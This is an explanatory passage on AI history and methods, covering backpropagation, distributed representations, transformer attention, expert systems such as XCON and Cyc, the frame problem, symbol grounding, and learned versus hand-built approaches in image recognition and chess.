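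1. The output unit's error signal is the gap multiplied by the slope: (1 − 0.5) × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125.
2. The weight into the output unit changes by 0.125 × 0.8 = 0.1, from 1.5 to 1.6.
3. The hidden unit's error signal is the output unit's signal, multiplied by the old weight between them and by the hidden unit's own slope: 0.125 × 1.5 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.03.
4. The weight into the hidden unit changes by 0.03 × 1 = 0.03, from 1.39 to 1.42.

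With the new weights, and the bias unchanged for simplicity, the output is 0.522. Training repeats this step for many examples, usually with a much smaller learning rate.

In the backward pass, a hidden unit that feeds several others adds up the error signals coming back from all of them. This pass takes about as much computing as the forward pass, however many weights there are. Testing each weight separately would be impractical, because a network with a billion weights would have to run a billion times for each update.

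Unlike the perceptron's learning rule, backpropagation is not guaranteed to find a solution whenever one exists. Without hidden units, and with outputs that are plain weighted sums, the loss forms a bowl with one lowest point. Hidden units add dips where gradient descent can get stuck. Rumelhart and colleagues reported that this seldom mattered in their simulations, and it has seldom mattered in far larger networks, though nobody has a full explanation. They also noted that David Parker and Yann LeCun had independently developed similar methods in 1985.

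### Hinton's family trees

Hinton (1986), in *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, used backpropagation to find out what hidden units come to represent. He drew two family trees of the same shape, one with twelve English people and one with twelve Italians. Twelve relationships, such as "father" and "aunt", link these people in 104 facts of the form "Colin has aunt Jennifer". The network received a person and a relationship and had to switch on the output units for everyone who completed the fact, such as both of Colin's aunts.

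The input used a local representation, with one unit for each person, so nothing in it indicated that Colin was English or young, or that he resembled anyone else. The 24 input units for people fed only six hidden units, which forced the network to represent each person as a pattern over those six. It did the same for the relationships. Two further hidden layers combined the patterns and led to the output.

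After 1,500 passes through 100 of the facts, the network answered all of them correctly. One of the six units for people distinguished the English from the Italians. Another coded a person's generation, with an intermediate level of activity for the middle generation, and a third coded the branch of the family. Hinton had not specified any of these features. The network learned them because they helped to predict the answers. None of the six units coded a person's sex, probably because the relationship already determines the sex of the answer (an aunt is always a woman).

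Most of the six units ignored nationality. An English person and the Italian in the same position therefore had very similar patterns, so what the network learned about one family carried over to the other. Hinton trained it twice from different random starting weights and tested it on the four facts he had held back. It got all four right in one run and three in the other. This was a very small test, and the network did much worse when many more facts were missing from its training.

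A symbolic system could do the same task with rules like the grandparent rule. The network made weaker inferences, which Hinton called micro-inferences. One might be that if the first person is old and the relationship joins people of the same age, the answer is old too. No single micro-inference picks out a person, but several together can. Hinton's units were also unusually easy to interpret. To help with this, he shrank every weight by 0.2% after each update, so that only useful weights stayed large.

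### Benefits and costs of shared weights

Patterns like these, spread over units that many items share, are called distributed representations. Six on-off units can form 64 patterns, enough for 64 items, whereas a local representation would need 64 units. Similar items can also have similar patterns, which random or local codes do not allow.

Word vectors apply the same idea to a whole vocabulary. A word vector is a list of numbers, often several hundred, that represents a word. Training adjusts the numbers so that they help predict which words appear near each other. *Speech and Language Processing*, a widely used textbook, illustrates why this captures something of meaning (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026). A reader who knows "hard" but not "difficult" can guess that they mean much the same after seeing both words near "steep hill" and "decision". Training gives such words similar vectors, so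 a program that learns to respond to "hard" will respond in nearly the same way to "difficult".

Distributed coding also makes many networks tolerant of damage. Deleting one rule from an expert system can remove an ability entirely. When Terrence Sejnowski and Charles Rosenberg damaged the weights of NETtalk, a 1980s network that learned to pronounce English text, its performance declined gradually as the damage increased. However, in 2024 Mengxia Yu and colleagues found that removing one exceptionally influential weight from some large language models left them unable to produce sensible text.

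Because concepts share weights, new learning can overwrite old. As Hinton pointed out, changing the weights to store a fact about one concept also changes the network's stored knowledge of concepts with similar patterns. This is useful if the new fact applies to them too, but harmful otherwise. In 1989 Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a network on sums that involved adding one, and then on sums that involved adding two. By the time it had learned the second set, it had lost the first. This is called catastrophic forgetting. Mixing old examples into the new training reduces it, but a symbolic system avoids it altogether because adding a fact to its store leaves the others unchanged.

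### Transformer language models

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. Most English tokens correspond roughly to words, but tokens in other languages tend to be shorter. For example, Jurafsky and Martin count 27 tokens in the twelve-word German title of one of Einstein's papers. The model then looks up a vector for each token and adds information about the token's position.

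These starting vectors are the same in every context, which is not enough for understanding a sentence. Jurafsky and Martin's 2025 draft of the same textbook compares a chicken that didn't cross the road because "it" was too tired with one that didn't cross because "it" was too wide. "It" refers to the chicken in the first case and the road in the second, so its vector has to include information from the words around it. The transformer, the type of network behind nearly all large language models, uses attention to do this.

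For each token, attention multiplies the current vector by three tables of learned weights to produce three new vectors. The query represents what the token is looking for, the key represents what it offers to other tokens, and the value is the information it passes on. The output for token i is

outputᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼvⱼ, where αᵢⱼ = softmax(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d)

Here qᵢ · kⱼ is the dot product of the query of token i and the key of token j. To compute it, the model multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds the results. A larger dot product means a better match. Dividing by the square root of d, the number of entries in each vector, keeps the scores from growing too large. Softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, so the final values are positive and sum to 1.

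Suppose the text is "muddy river bank" and the model is updating "bank", whose query is (2, 0, 1, 1). The vectors have four numbers, so the model divides each dot product by 2.

| Token | Key | Dot product with query | Score | Attention weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| muddy | (0, 1, 1, 1) | 2 | 1 | 0.090 | (1, 0) |
| river | (2, 1, 1, 1) | 6 | 3 | 0.665 | (3, 0) |
| bank | (1, 0, 1, 1) | 4 | 2 | 0.245 | (1, 1) |

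The output is 0.090 × (1, 0) + 0.665 × (3, 0) + 0.245 × (1, 1) = (2.33, 0.245). If the first number represented a connection with water and the second a connection with money, the value for "bank" would be balanced at (1, 1), and attention would have shifted it strongly towards water. In a real model, the individual numbers rarely have such clear meanings.

A model that predicts text from left to right uses only the current token and earlier ones, so the vector for "muddy" cannot include information from "river", which comes later. Each attention layer in the original 2017 transformer had eight heads, or sets of query, key and value weights, and each head could pick up a different kind of relationship. The model combines the heads' results and adds them to the token's existing vector. It then applies an ordinary network with one hidden layer to each token separately and adds that result too.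 Large models repeat this sequence dozens of times.

Griffiths and colleagues compare attention to looking up an address in memory, because information at one position can direct the model to another. Early symbolic programs depended on list processing, which works on the same principle. Unlike an address in a list, which leads to exactly one place, attention blends information from several positions in proportions that the model has learned.

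At the end, the model turns the last token's vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin, the model reads "So long and thanks for" and assigns a probability of 0.44 to "all" and 0.33 to "the". The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the token that came next in the text. If that token is "all", the loss is −ln 0.44 = 0.82. If the model had assigned it a probability of 0.9, the loss would have been 0.11. Training uses backpropagation to adjust all the weights, including those that produce the queries, keys and values, to reduce this loss, and repeats the process over trillions of tokens of text.

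Predicting text well requires knowledge beyond grammar. To complete "The square root of 4 is", a model needs some arithmetic, and to complete "With roses, dahlias, and peonies, I was surrounded by", it helps to know that these are flowers. In learning to predict, the model also picks up associations that developers don't want, such as following "the professor said that" with "he". To write text, the model picks a token according to the probabilities it predicts, adds it to the end of the text and predicts again.

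Developers then train the model further. In instruction tuning, the model still predicts tokens, but the text consists of instructions followed by good responses. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and receives a reward for each. The reward may come from a second network trained to predict which answers people prefer. For mathematics and programming, the reward often comes from an automatic check of the result.

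Suppose a model writes four solutions to a problem and only one is correct. The correct one gets a reward of 1, the others get 0, and the average is 0.25. One common method raises the probability of every token in the correct solution in proportion to 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, and lowers the probability of the tokens in the others in proportion to 0.25. Nobody has to show the model how to reach the answer, so it can find methods that its training text did not contain. However, a correct answer reached by faulty reasoning still earns the full reward, so the update makes the faulty steps more likely too.

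### Evolutionary algorithms

Evolutionary algorithms also take a natural process as their model, but they do not need a slope. An algorithm of this kind could set the weights for "winner", "invoice" and "meeting" in the spam filter as follows:

1. Create a population of 50 candidates, each a list of three random weights.
2. Run the filter with each list on labelled messages and count how many it classifies correctly. This count is the candidate's fitness.
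3. Choose pairs of parents at random, favouring those with higher fitness.
4. Combine each pair. If the parents are (2.0, 0.5, −1.0) and (3.0, −0.4, 0.2), a child that takes its first weight from one and the rest from the other is (2.0, −0.4, 0.2).
5. Mutate some of the children by adding small random numbers, which might change −0.4 to −0.6.
6. Replace the least fit candidates with the children and return to step 2, until fitness stops improving.

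Combination and mutation can make a child worse as easily as better. The lists improve because selection gives the better ones more descendants.

The number of correctly classified messages changes in whole steps, so it has no useful slope, and gradient descent would need a smooth substitute such as the squared error. Evolution can use the count directly. It can also work on things that have no weights to adjust, such as the text of a program or the number of layers in a network. However, each test produces only one number for a whole candidate, whereas backpropagation gives a direction for every weight. This disadvantage is negligible with three weights but large with a billion, so developers train nearly all large networks with gradients. It also helps explain why SpamAssassin's perceptron learned in seconds what had taken the genetic algorithm hours.

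### How brain-like are neural networks?

Smolensky placed his models above the level of nerve cells and compared them with the brain's cortex feature by feature. Both store knowledge in adjustable connections between many elements, and both have states that vary continuously. But neurons send discrete pulses over long distances and combine incoming signals in intricate ways, while his units exchanged continuous values and added them up. He also noticed that designers were increasingly choosing features for mathematical rather than biological reasons. Transformers continue this trend, since their attention mechanism came from research on machine translation.

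Foradori and colleagues point out that synapses, the junctions between neurons, store information where the brain processes it. Digital chips instead move weights between memory and processor, which often takes more energy than the arithmetic.

Learning is the most doubtful part of the comparison with the brain. Hinton called backpropagation highly implausible as a model of learning in real neural networks. It sends error signals backwards along the connections that carried activity forwards, and he knew of nothing like that in the brain. In 2016 Timothy Lillicrap and colleagues weakened the objection by showing that networks can still learn when the error signals return through separate connections with fixed random weights. This makes a biological version easier to imagine, but it is still unknown whether the brain does anything equivalent.

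Trained networks nevertheless predict some brain recordings well. Researchers present the same pictures or sentences to a network and to people or animals. They use some of the data to fit a formula that predicts brain activity from the activity of the network's units, then test the formula on the rest. In 2014 Daniel Yamins and colleagues found that the better a network was at recognizing objects, the better it predicted the responses of neurons in monkeys' visual cortex.

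Guest and Martin (2025) argue in *A Metatheory of Classical and Modern Connectionism* that researchers draw overly strong conclusions from such results. In their account, connectionists before about 2010 built networks to explore what a theory of the mind implied, and accepted that a good fit never proves that a model is the true explanation, whereas many later researchers have made prediction itself the goal. Guest and Martin also see conflicts of interest, because technology companies fund some of the science and keep the code and training data of many models secret.

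Guest and Martin's earlier paper, *On logical inference over brains, behaviour, and artificial neural networks* (2023), questions whether a model's performance, or its match with brain activity, supports claims about how the brain works. The inference is weak because systems that work differently can still match. For example, a quartz watch predicts the position of a sundial's shadow almost perfectly, even though the watch contains a vibrating crystal and the sundial has no moving parts. Similarly, a network and a brain might match because both respond to the same features of a sentence, even if they process those features differently.

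This objection is right about single scores, but it is weaker against more specific predictions. *The neuroconnectionist research programme* (2022) defends neural networks as a way to state testable theories about the brain. In 2024 Greta Tuckute and colleagues used a language model to select new sentences that should raise or lower activity in the brain's language areas. The sentences had the predicted effects in people whose data had not been used to fit the model.

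In 2025 Ariel Goldstein and colleagues used implanted electrodes to record the brain activity of four epilepsy patients during about 100 hours of everyday conversation. They compared the recordings with Whisper, a network that transcribes speech. Its vectors for speech sounds best predicted activity in areas involved in hearing and speaking, while its vectors for words did better in higher language areas. The predictions also held for conversations that the researchers had not used to fit them. An overall correlation alone would not produce this division between areas, so the result suggests that the network and the brain organize some of the same information in a similar order. It provides little evidence about whether they acquired it in similar ways.

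Other experiments look for inputs that networks and people respond to differently. In 2019, Jenelle Feather and colleagues reported constructing images and sounds that produced almost the same activity in a network's later layers as natural ones did. People often could not recognize the constructed versions.

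## Why did hand-built symbolic systems stall?

A hand-built symbolic system can grow only as fast as people can find the right rules, write them down and keep them correct. XCON, the best-known commercial expert system of the 1980s, shows how much work this took in one narrow field. Cyc, which began in 1984, was an attempt to write down common sense in general.

### XCON and the cost of upkeep

Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) let customers choose the parts of their VAX computers from about 420 components, so most orders were one of a kind. Some orders combined parts that would not work together, and about a fifth lacked something essential. Technical editors checked each order by hand and drew diagrams for the assemblers. DEC had already failed to automate this work with ordinary programs when John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University took it on in December 1978. *The Formative Years*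 (1981) describes the first two years of the resulting program, which McDermott called R1 and DEC renamed XCON.

XCON worked by forward chaining. One of its rules was roughly that if the current task is to place modules in slots, the next module is one that connects terminals, and a suitable rack has enough free slots, the program should check whether there is panel space for the module. The rules' conditions were so detailed that the program hardly ever had to undo a step. XCON thus avoided an exponentially growing search, but only because people had supplied the knowledge that made search unnecessary.

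| Date | Rules | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| April 1979 | 250 | Prototype for simple orders |
| September 1979 | 750 | Special cases added |
| June 1980 | 500 | Rewritten without redundant rules |
| December 1980 | 850 | New functions and missing knowledge added |
| 1984 | 2,500 | Covers all VAX-11 computers made in the US |
| 1987 | 6,200 | DEC is writing a successor |
| 1989 | over 10,000 | Still in use |

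The figures up to 1980 are McDermott's. *R1 And Beyond*, which Polit wrote from inside DEC, gives the 1984 figure, and *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) gives the 1987 figure. The last figure comes from Virginia Barker and Dennis O'Connor of DEC.

Time's *Putting Knowledge to Work* reported that XCON configured almost every DEC computer and saved the company $25 million a year. Course notes from the University of Auckland give DEC's own claim as about $40 million. Other companies followed DEC, and Time reported that Du Pont had 200 such systems in use and expected 2,000 by 1990.

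But Soloway and colleagues also reported that about half of XCON's rules changed every year, mostly because DEC's products changed. With 6,200 rules, that meant about 3,100 changes a year, or about 12 every working day. The program still performed well, but it was getting harder to change, so DEC developed a new rule language, RIME, and began rewriting XCON in it. McDermott had needed less than one person-year to produce a version good enough for regular use. DEC then planned a group of twelve to maintain it, and Polit judged that maintenance was probably the largest cost of any expert system.

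### The knowledge acquisition bottleneck

Edward Feigenbaum, a pioneer of expert systems, used the term "knowledge acquisition bottleneck" for the difficulty of getting specialists' knowledge into a program. The specialists at DEC could not simply list what they knew, so McDermott had to run XCON on real orders and show them the results. When they saw a mistake, they could explain what was wrong, and they often remembered several related points that nobody had mentioned. In April 1979 McDermott guessed that the program had about half the knowledge it needed. It actually had a third, because the special cases took twice as many rules as the basic task.

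Testing did not reveal how much of XCON's knowledge was missing or wrong, because the test orders covered a tiny fraction of the possible ones. In late 1979 six specialists checked the program's output for 50 orders and found only 12 mistakes, all easy to fix. DEC expected XCON to get at least 90% of orders right before long, but from May to December 1980 the factories filed problem reports on about 40% of orders. The causes were split fairly evenly among wrong component descriptions, wrong rules, missing rules, errors in the input, and misunderstandings by the person reporting. The first three were faults in XCON's own knowledge, and they affected roughly a quarter of all orders.

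One gap in XCON's knowledge concerned factory practice rather than computers. XCON added missing parts to incomplete orders, which was one of the main reasons for building it. In July 1980 a factory manager complained that this made the program less useful. When an order was incomplete, the factory assembled what it could and asked the customer about the rest, so it needed a diagram without the extra parts. McDermott was shocked. The practice was routine at the factory, but no one had mentioned it in a year and a half of interviews. He fixed the problem with about 50 new rules that made XCON configure incomplete orders twice.

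### Brittleness

An expert system can be reliable within its field and fail badly just outside it, without warning. Researchers call this brittleness. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, traced it to rules that encode ready-made tactics rather than first principles, in systems that often do not state where their knowledge ends. They cited MYCIN, which advised on infections, as a well-known example.

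John McCarthy, a founder of AI, had described a failure of this kind in 1984. Given a patient with cholera bacteria in the intestines, MYCIN recommended only two weeks of an antibiotic. The drug would presumably have killed the bacteria, but the patient would have died of fluid loss long before then. MYCIN had rules for matching drugs to bacteria but no information about how to keep a patient alive. A physician would have noticed the omission, so the advice was dangerous only to someone who relied on it completely.

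XCON had a milder form of the same weakness. Its early versions laid out all the cabinets in a straight line, assuming that every customer's room was long enough, so they could not work out the lengths of some cables. Handling the shapes of real rooms took about 100 more rules.

### Cyc

Douglas Lenat, who started Cyc at a research consortium in Texas, thought that such failures all happened because programs lacked the everyday knowledge that people fall back on when their specialist knowledge runs out. He proposed to write that knowledge down once, for every program to use. Lenat (1995) gave as examples that people have to be awake to eat, and that half a lump of peanut butter is a lump of peanut butter but half a table is not a table. Textbooks and encyclopedias seldom state such things because their writers assume that every reader knows them. Lenat expected that once Cyc contained enough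 of this knowledge, it would learn the rest by reading and running its own experiments.

*Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (2023), by Lenat and the psychologist Gary Marcus, describes how staff wrote Cyc's axioms. They identified each axiom individually, wrote it in a logical language called CycL, and then checked whether it was true by default, whether it was general enough, and in which contexts it held. A statement about vampires, for example, may hold in the context of *Dracula* but not in that of biology. Cyc drew conclusions from these axioms much as a theorem prover does.

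In 1986 Lenat estimated that Cyc would need at least 250,000 rules. It contained about a million assertions by 1994 and about 24.5 million by 2017. Liu's 2025 critical history, *Cyc*, put the total at 30 million after forty years, $200 million and 2,000 person-years of work. That averages one assertion for every eight minutes of work. The spending was modest by the standards of current AI, and the staff wrote far more than Lenat had first thought necessary, but Cyc never reached the point where it could take over the work of expanding its own knowledge.

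Cyc did find some commercial uses. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 years worth of knowledge finally goes to work* (2016) described a system for financial firms that spotted one potential case of insider dealing. An organizational chart showed that two people had once sat next to each other, and Cyc had a rule from which it could infer that they knew each other. A narrow expert system would have missed this useful inference, but one potential case, described by the company itself, is weak evidence.

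Common-sense knowledge was also brittle when it was entered as separate statements. The textbook *Deep Learning* (2016) describes how Cyc processed a story about a man named Fred shaving. Cyc contained the axiom that people have no electrical parts. It treated the electric razor Fred was holding as part of an entity called "Fred while shaving", so it detected a contradiction and asked whether Fred was still a person while he shaved. Adding an axiom about holding things could resolve this case, but the next story might need one about wearing a hearing aid.

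Liu concludes that Cyc failed and that there is still no evidence of its general intelligence. Cycorp, which has run the project since 1994, kept most of the system closed, so Liu's conclusion is hard to test and few researchers built on the work. In *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, Wolfram (2023) called Cyc a "magnificent experiment" and admitted that he had never managed to use it.

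*A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI* (Chaudhri, Baru and colleagues, 2025) reports the conclusions of a workshop of over 50 researchers, many of them specialists in symbolic methods. It notes that Cyc continues, and it treats as still open a question that Lenat asked in 1995: how far could a user get with something simpler that lacked everyday common sense? But it also lists tasks that Lenat had meant Cyc to support, such as machine translation and speech understanding, and credits much of the progress on them to neural networks and to knowledge graphs, which are databases of facts about named things. *KNOW* (2024) goes further, arguing that language models already hold much of the tacit knowledge that Cyc's staff were trying to write down. It is now fairly clear that nobody needed Cyc for ordinary work with language. Lenat's question remains open only for uses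 that require knowledge a person can inspect and verify.

### The frame problem

A system that acts needs more than a complete list of facts about the world, because its actions change some facts and leave others alone. In *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence* (1969), McCarthy and Patrick Hayes tried to describe actions in pure logic and found that they had to state what each action does not change. They called this the frame problem.

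Suppose a robot can switch on a lamp, open a door, paint a box and push the box into the next room. The relevant facts are whether the lamp is on, whether the door is open, what colour the box is and where it is. Each action changes one fact, so four axioms describe the changes. Nothing yet implies that a red box is still red after the robot opens the door. That takes another axiom:

If colour(box, red, s), then colour(box, red, result(open-door, s))

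Here s is a situation, and result(open-door, s) is the situation after the robot opens the door in s. Four actions and four facts make 16 pairs. In four of these pairs the action changes the fact, so the other 12 each need a "frame axiom", a rule that the action leaves the fact unchanged. With 100 actions, 1,000 facts and five changes per action, there would be 500 axioms about change and 99,500 frame axioms.

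The delete lists of STRIPS make frame axioms unnecessary, but they are a convention outside logic, and logicians wanted the same effect within it. McCarthy and others developed systems with a default rule that facts persist, in which the preferred account of events is the one with the fewest exceptions. In 1986 Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott (not the McDermott who wrote XCON) found a simple story in which this rule fails to single out the expected account. Someone loads a gun, waits, and fires it at a man. In the expected account, the gun stays loaded during the wait and the man dies, so his death is the only exception. In another account, the gun mysteriously becomes unloaded during the wait and the man survives. This account also has one exception, so the default rule gives no reason to prefer the first.

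Raymond Reiter published a better solution in 1991, in a paper whose title includes "a simple solution (sometimes)". He wrote one axiom for each fact, covering all actions. For example, the box is red after an action if and only if either the action painted it red, or it was already red and the action did not paint it another colour. The small example then needs four axioms instead of 16, and the large one needs 1,000 instead of 100,000.

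Reiter's method works only if whoever writes the axioms has listed everything that can change each fact. Indirect effects make this difficult. For example, pushing the box also moves a cup standing on it and may spill the coffee. Preconditions make it difficult too, because any number of unusual circumstances could stop an action from working, such as the box being nailed to the floor.

Philosophers use "frame problem" for the broader problem of how a system can tell what is relevant without first considering everything. Daniel Dennett illustrated it in *Cognitive Wheels* (1984) with a robot whose spare battery is on a wagon in a room with a time bomb. The robot pulls the wagon out, but the bomb is on the wagon too. Its designers build a second robot that works out the consequences of its actions. The bomb goes off just after this robot has proved that pulling the wagon will not change the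 colour of the walls. More efficient axioms would let it prove this faster, but would not make it consider the bomb first.

### Dreyfus on skill

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had been arguing since the 1960s that symbolic AI rested on a mistake about human knowledge. He thought AI researchers had taken from philosophers such as Descartes and Leibniz the idea that understanding consists of representations and rules. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), he argued that understanding consists mostly of skill, which people acquire through having bodies, needs and long practice in particular situations.

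One of Dreyfus's arguments is a regress. Every practical rule has exceptions, so a person who follows it needs to know when it applies. If that knowledge is another rule, it has exceptions too. The series must end somewhere, and Dreyfus thought it ended in a practical grasp of situations that nobody has put into rules.

He and his brother Stuart added an account of how people learn. A novice driver changes gear at a speed the instructor has specified. With experience, the driver starts to notice the sound of the engine and the slope of the road, and eventually changes gear without thinking. If asked for a rule, an expert driver can only reconstruct something like what beginners learn. On this account, an expert system built from interviews with experts would capture a competent beginner's knowledge.

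XCON fits this account only in part. DEC's specialists could not state their knowledge when asked, but McDermott extracted a working set of rules from their corrections, and at the level of detail it covered, the program outperformed the people it replaced. Configuring computers is an unusually favourable case, because engineers had designed the parts to fit together in definite ways. The example of Fred's razor is closer to what Dreyfus had in mind.

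The regress concerns rules about the task, such as when to change gear, so it also does not show that a computer cannot have skills. A neural network that steers a car follows rules too, but these are rules for multiplying and adding numbers, with no exceptions that call for judgement. So Dreyfus was largely right about hand-written knowledge but wrong where he inferred limits on machines in general. Smolensky's hypothesis that concept-level rules only approximate intuition is a more careful version of Dreyfus's idea.

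### Symbol grounding

Dreyfus questioned whether rules could capture what people know, and Stevan Harnad, in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), asked how the tokens in the rules could mean anything to the system that uses them. He compared a symbol system to someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, where each entry leads only to more characters. Cyc's token for peanut butter likewise led to other tokens, such as those for food and for spreading. Only the people who wrote and read the axioms connected it with actual peanut butter.

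Harnad's remedy was to build symbols on categories learned through the senses. He proposed three kinds of representation:

1. Iconic representations are copies of what the senses receive, such as the shape of a particular horse on the retina. They allow a system to judge how similar two things look.
2. Categorical representations keep only the features that reliably distinguish members of a category from other things. They allow the system to identify a horse as a horse. Harnad suggested that neural networks could learn these features from examples.
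3. Symbolic representations combine the names of such categories into descriptions.

A system with grounded categories for "horse" and "stripes" could learn from words alone that a zebra is a horse with stripes, and then recognize the first zebra it saw. This account is weaker for words like "justice", which have no characteristic look. Harnad held that these words get their meaning through chains of definitions that end in grounded words, but he did not work out any such chain in detail.

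Language models revived the grounding problem because they learn mostly from text. In *Language Writ Large* (2025), Harnad argued that a model trained only on text can connect words only to other words. It uses "horse" well because the people who wrote the text had connected the word to horses, but the model cannot make that connection itself. In *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière argued that an internal state is about something in the world if it carries information about that thing and has the function of doing so. Human writing passes on such information. When developers then train a model to give true answers, they select the states that track the facts, which gives those states that function.

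Part of the disagreement is about what grounding is. Harnad's standard requires a system to pick out things through its senses, so text alone cannot meet it, though text can be enough under the other standard. Many current models also learn from images, which gives them some of the sensory categories Harnad asked for.

### Where symbolic methods succeeded

Defenders of symbolic AI reply that this history leaves out the field's successes, since people stop calling a method AI once it works. Colleagues attribute a similar complaint to McCarthy. The complaint has some merit. A*, a search algorithm that became standard for finding routes, came out of the same robot project as STRIPS. Compilers for several programming languages use Robinson's unification to check that a program uses data types consistently. Software that does algebra and calculus descends from AI programs of the 1960s.

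These successes all came in subjects that people had already made formal. A road map shows which roads meet, and mathematicians agree on the rules of algebra. No one has to extract the knowledge from an expert's intuition, and the rules leave out little that the program needs.

Configuration became easier for the same reason. *A Knowledge-Based Configurator that Supports Sales, Engineering, and Manufacturing* (Wright, Weixelbaum and colleagues, 1993) describes PROSE, a spiritual successor to XCON that AT&T used for telephone equipment. Its knowledge came largely from engineering drawings. For instance, interface modules and monitoring modules share seven slots in one type of shelf, so the shelf can hold at most seven of these modules in total. Preparing a factory order by hand had taken 7 to 14 days, and PROSE could do it at the push of a button. Some of the products changed almost as fast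 as DEC's had, but AT&T coped better because it kept the facts about products separate from the rest of the program, in a deliberately simple language that let the software detect many contradictions automatically.

Purely symbolic methods remain in wide use for work of this kind:

- **Calculation by fixed rules.** Chaudhri and colleagues give income tax as a case where written rules work better than learning from data, because the rules already exist and the result has to be accurate and open to inspection. They also point to Wolfram Alpha, which computes answers to questions such as the value of 3 to the power 73.
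- **Checking designs and software.** Besides chip designers, cloud companies rely on logical solvers. Neha Rungta of Amazon Web Services reported in 2022 that the company ran a billion solver queries a day, to verify such things as who can get access to a customer's data.
- **Databases of facts and terms.** Google's knowledge graph and Wikidata store relationships among people, places and organizations. SNOMED CT, an international vocabulary for health records, defines over 350,000 medical concepts in a logic related to the one behind PROSE, so that software can work out that viral pneumonia is an infectious disease.
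- **Scheduling and planning.** Constraint solvers draw up timetables and staff rosters.

None of these uses needs common sense, and Chaudhri and colleagues observe that the commercially successful knowledge graphs left it out entirely. They find the gap clearest in robotics, where a planner needs everyday knowledge about objects and tasks, but developers still build that knowledge anew for each project.

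## What did learning from data achieve, and what does it cost?

People can recognize a dog in a photograph but cannot say how they do it, so rules for vision are hard to write by hand. Researchers still designed large parts of vision systems by hand until 2012, when a network that learned almost everything from examples beat those systems in a public contest.

### Image recognition

The ImageNet contest supplied 1.2 million labelled photographs in 1,000 categories, including more than a hundred breeds of dog. A program made five guesses for each test photograph, and its answer counted as right if any guess matched the label.

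Most entries before 2012 worked in two stages. The first computed features that people had designed. A popular one, David Lowe's SIFT, divides a small patch of the image into 16 squares and records how strongly the brightness changes in eight directions within each. These 128 numbers change little when the object turns or the light gets brighter. The second stage pooled the numbers from thousands of patches and passed them to a trained classifier, often a weighted sum like the one in the spam filter. These entries learned from data and were not symbolic systems, but people had still chosen which features they used.

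Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered AlexNet, a network with about 60 million weights that worked directly from pixels. Backpropagation set the weights in all eight layers. The first layer learned to detect edges and patches of colour, much as hand-designed features did, and later layers combined these into more complex patterns. AlexNet got 15.3% of the test photographs wrong, while the runner-up, which combined SIFT with other hand-designed features, got 26.2% wrong. The previous year's winner got 25.8% wrong, so another year of work on such features had brought no progress.

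AlexNet's design was similar to that of the much smaller networks Yann LeCun trained in 1989 to read handwritten digits. By 2012 there were far more labelled pictures and much faster chips, and AlexNet trained in less than a week on two graphics cards made for video games.

In 2015 a Microsoft entry reduced the error to 3.6%, compared with 5.1% for a researcher who had practised the task. The contest ended in 2017. By 2022 the best networks were right about 91% of the time on their first guess. Curtis Northcutt and colleagues had estimated that at least 6% of the labels in the usual test set were wrong, which made further gains hard to interpret. The scores also somewhat overstated the networks' accuracy. When Benjamin Recht and colleagues collected new photographs by the original procedure in 2019, accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points. Even so, learned features have replaced hand-designed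 ones for recognizing objects. SIFT is now used mainly in software that matches points between photographs, for example to make a three-dimensional model of a building.

### Chess

Chess should favour symbolic methods, since its rules are exact and a program can look ahead. Deep Blue looked ahead by assuming that each player would choose the best available move. It could skip some lines of play, because once a program finds one reply that refutes a move, it can ignore the other replies to that move. With 30 legal moves at each of ten turns, this method, alpha-beta pruning, at best reduces the number of outcomes to examine from 590 trillion to about 49 million.

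Deep Blue scored positions on about 8,000 features, such as the safety of the king. Its designers chose these with help from grandmasters and set most of the weights by hand.

AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, started with the rules of chess and no other chess knowledge. Its network takes a position and gives a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. A search then explores the moves, choosing at each step the one with the highest value of

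Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

Q is the average result of the lines explored after that move, P is the network's probability for the move, n is how often the search has tried it, N is how often the search has visited the position, and c is a constant. Suppose N is 100 and c is 1. A move with Q = 0.55 and P = 0.4 that the search has tried 60 times scores 0.55 + 0.4 × 10/61 = 0.62. A second move with Q = 0.5 and P = 0.3 that the search has tried only four times scores 0.5 + 0.3 × 10/5 = 1.1, so the search tries the second move next.

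AlphaZero learned by playing against itself. After each game, training moved the network's probabilities towards the moves the search had favoured, and its estimates of the result towards the actual result. A better network improved the search, which then gave the network better moves to imitate. In a match of 1,000 games against Stockfish, then a leading conventional program, AlphaZero won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest. It examined about 60,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 60 million, although it had special chips for running its network.

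Stockfish's developers responded in 2020 by adopting a neural evaluation based on a design that Yu Nasu had invented for shogi, or Japanese chess. One move changes only a few of the network's inputs, so the program can update the first layer's sums instead of recomputing them from scratch. This makes the network fast enough for a search that examines tens of millions of positions a second. The developers trained the network largely on positions that Stockfish had already scored by searching. In 2024 they deleted the old hand-written evaluation.

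Also in 2024, Anian Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a transformer to play chess without explicit search. It rates each legal move once and plays the highest-rated one. In fast games on Lichess, it reached a rating of 2,895 against people, which is grandmaster level, but only 2,299 against other programs.

| Program | What judges a position | Positions searched per second |
|---|---|---|
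| Deep Blue, 1997 | features and weights set mostly by hand | 200 million |
| AlphaZero, 2017 | network trained by self-play | 60,000 |
| Stockfish since 2020 | small network trained largely on search results | tens of millions |
| DeepMind's transformer, 2024 | network trained on Stockfish's scores | none |

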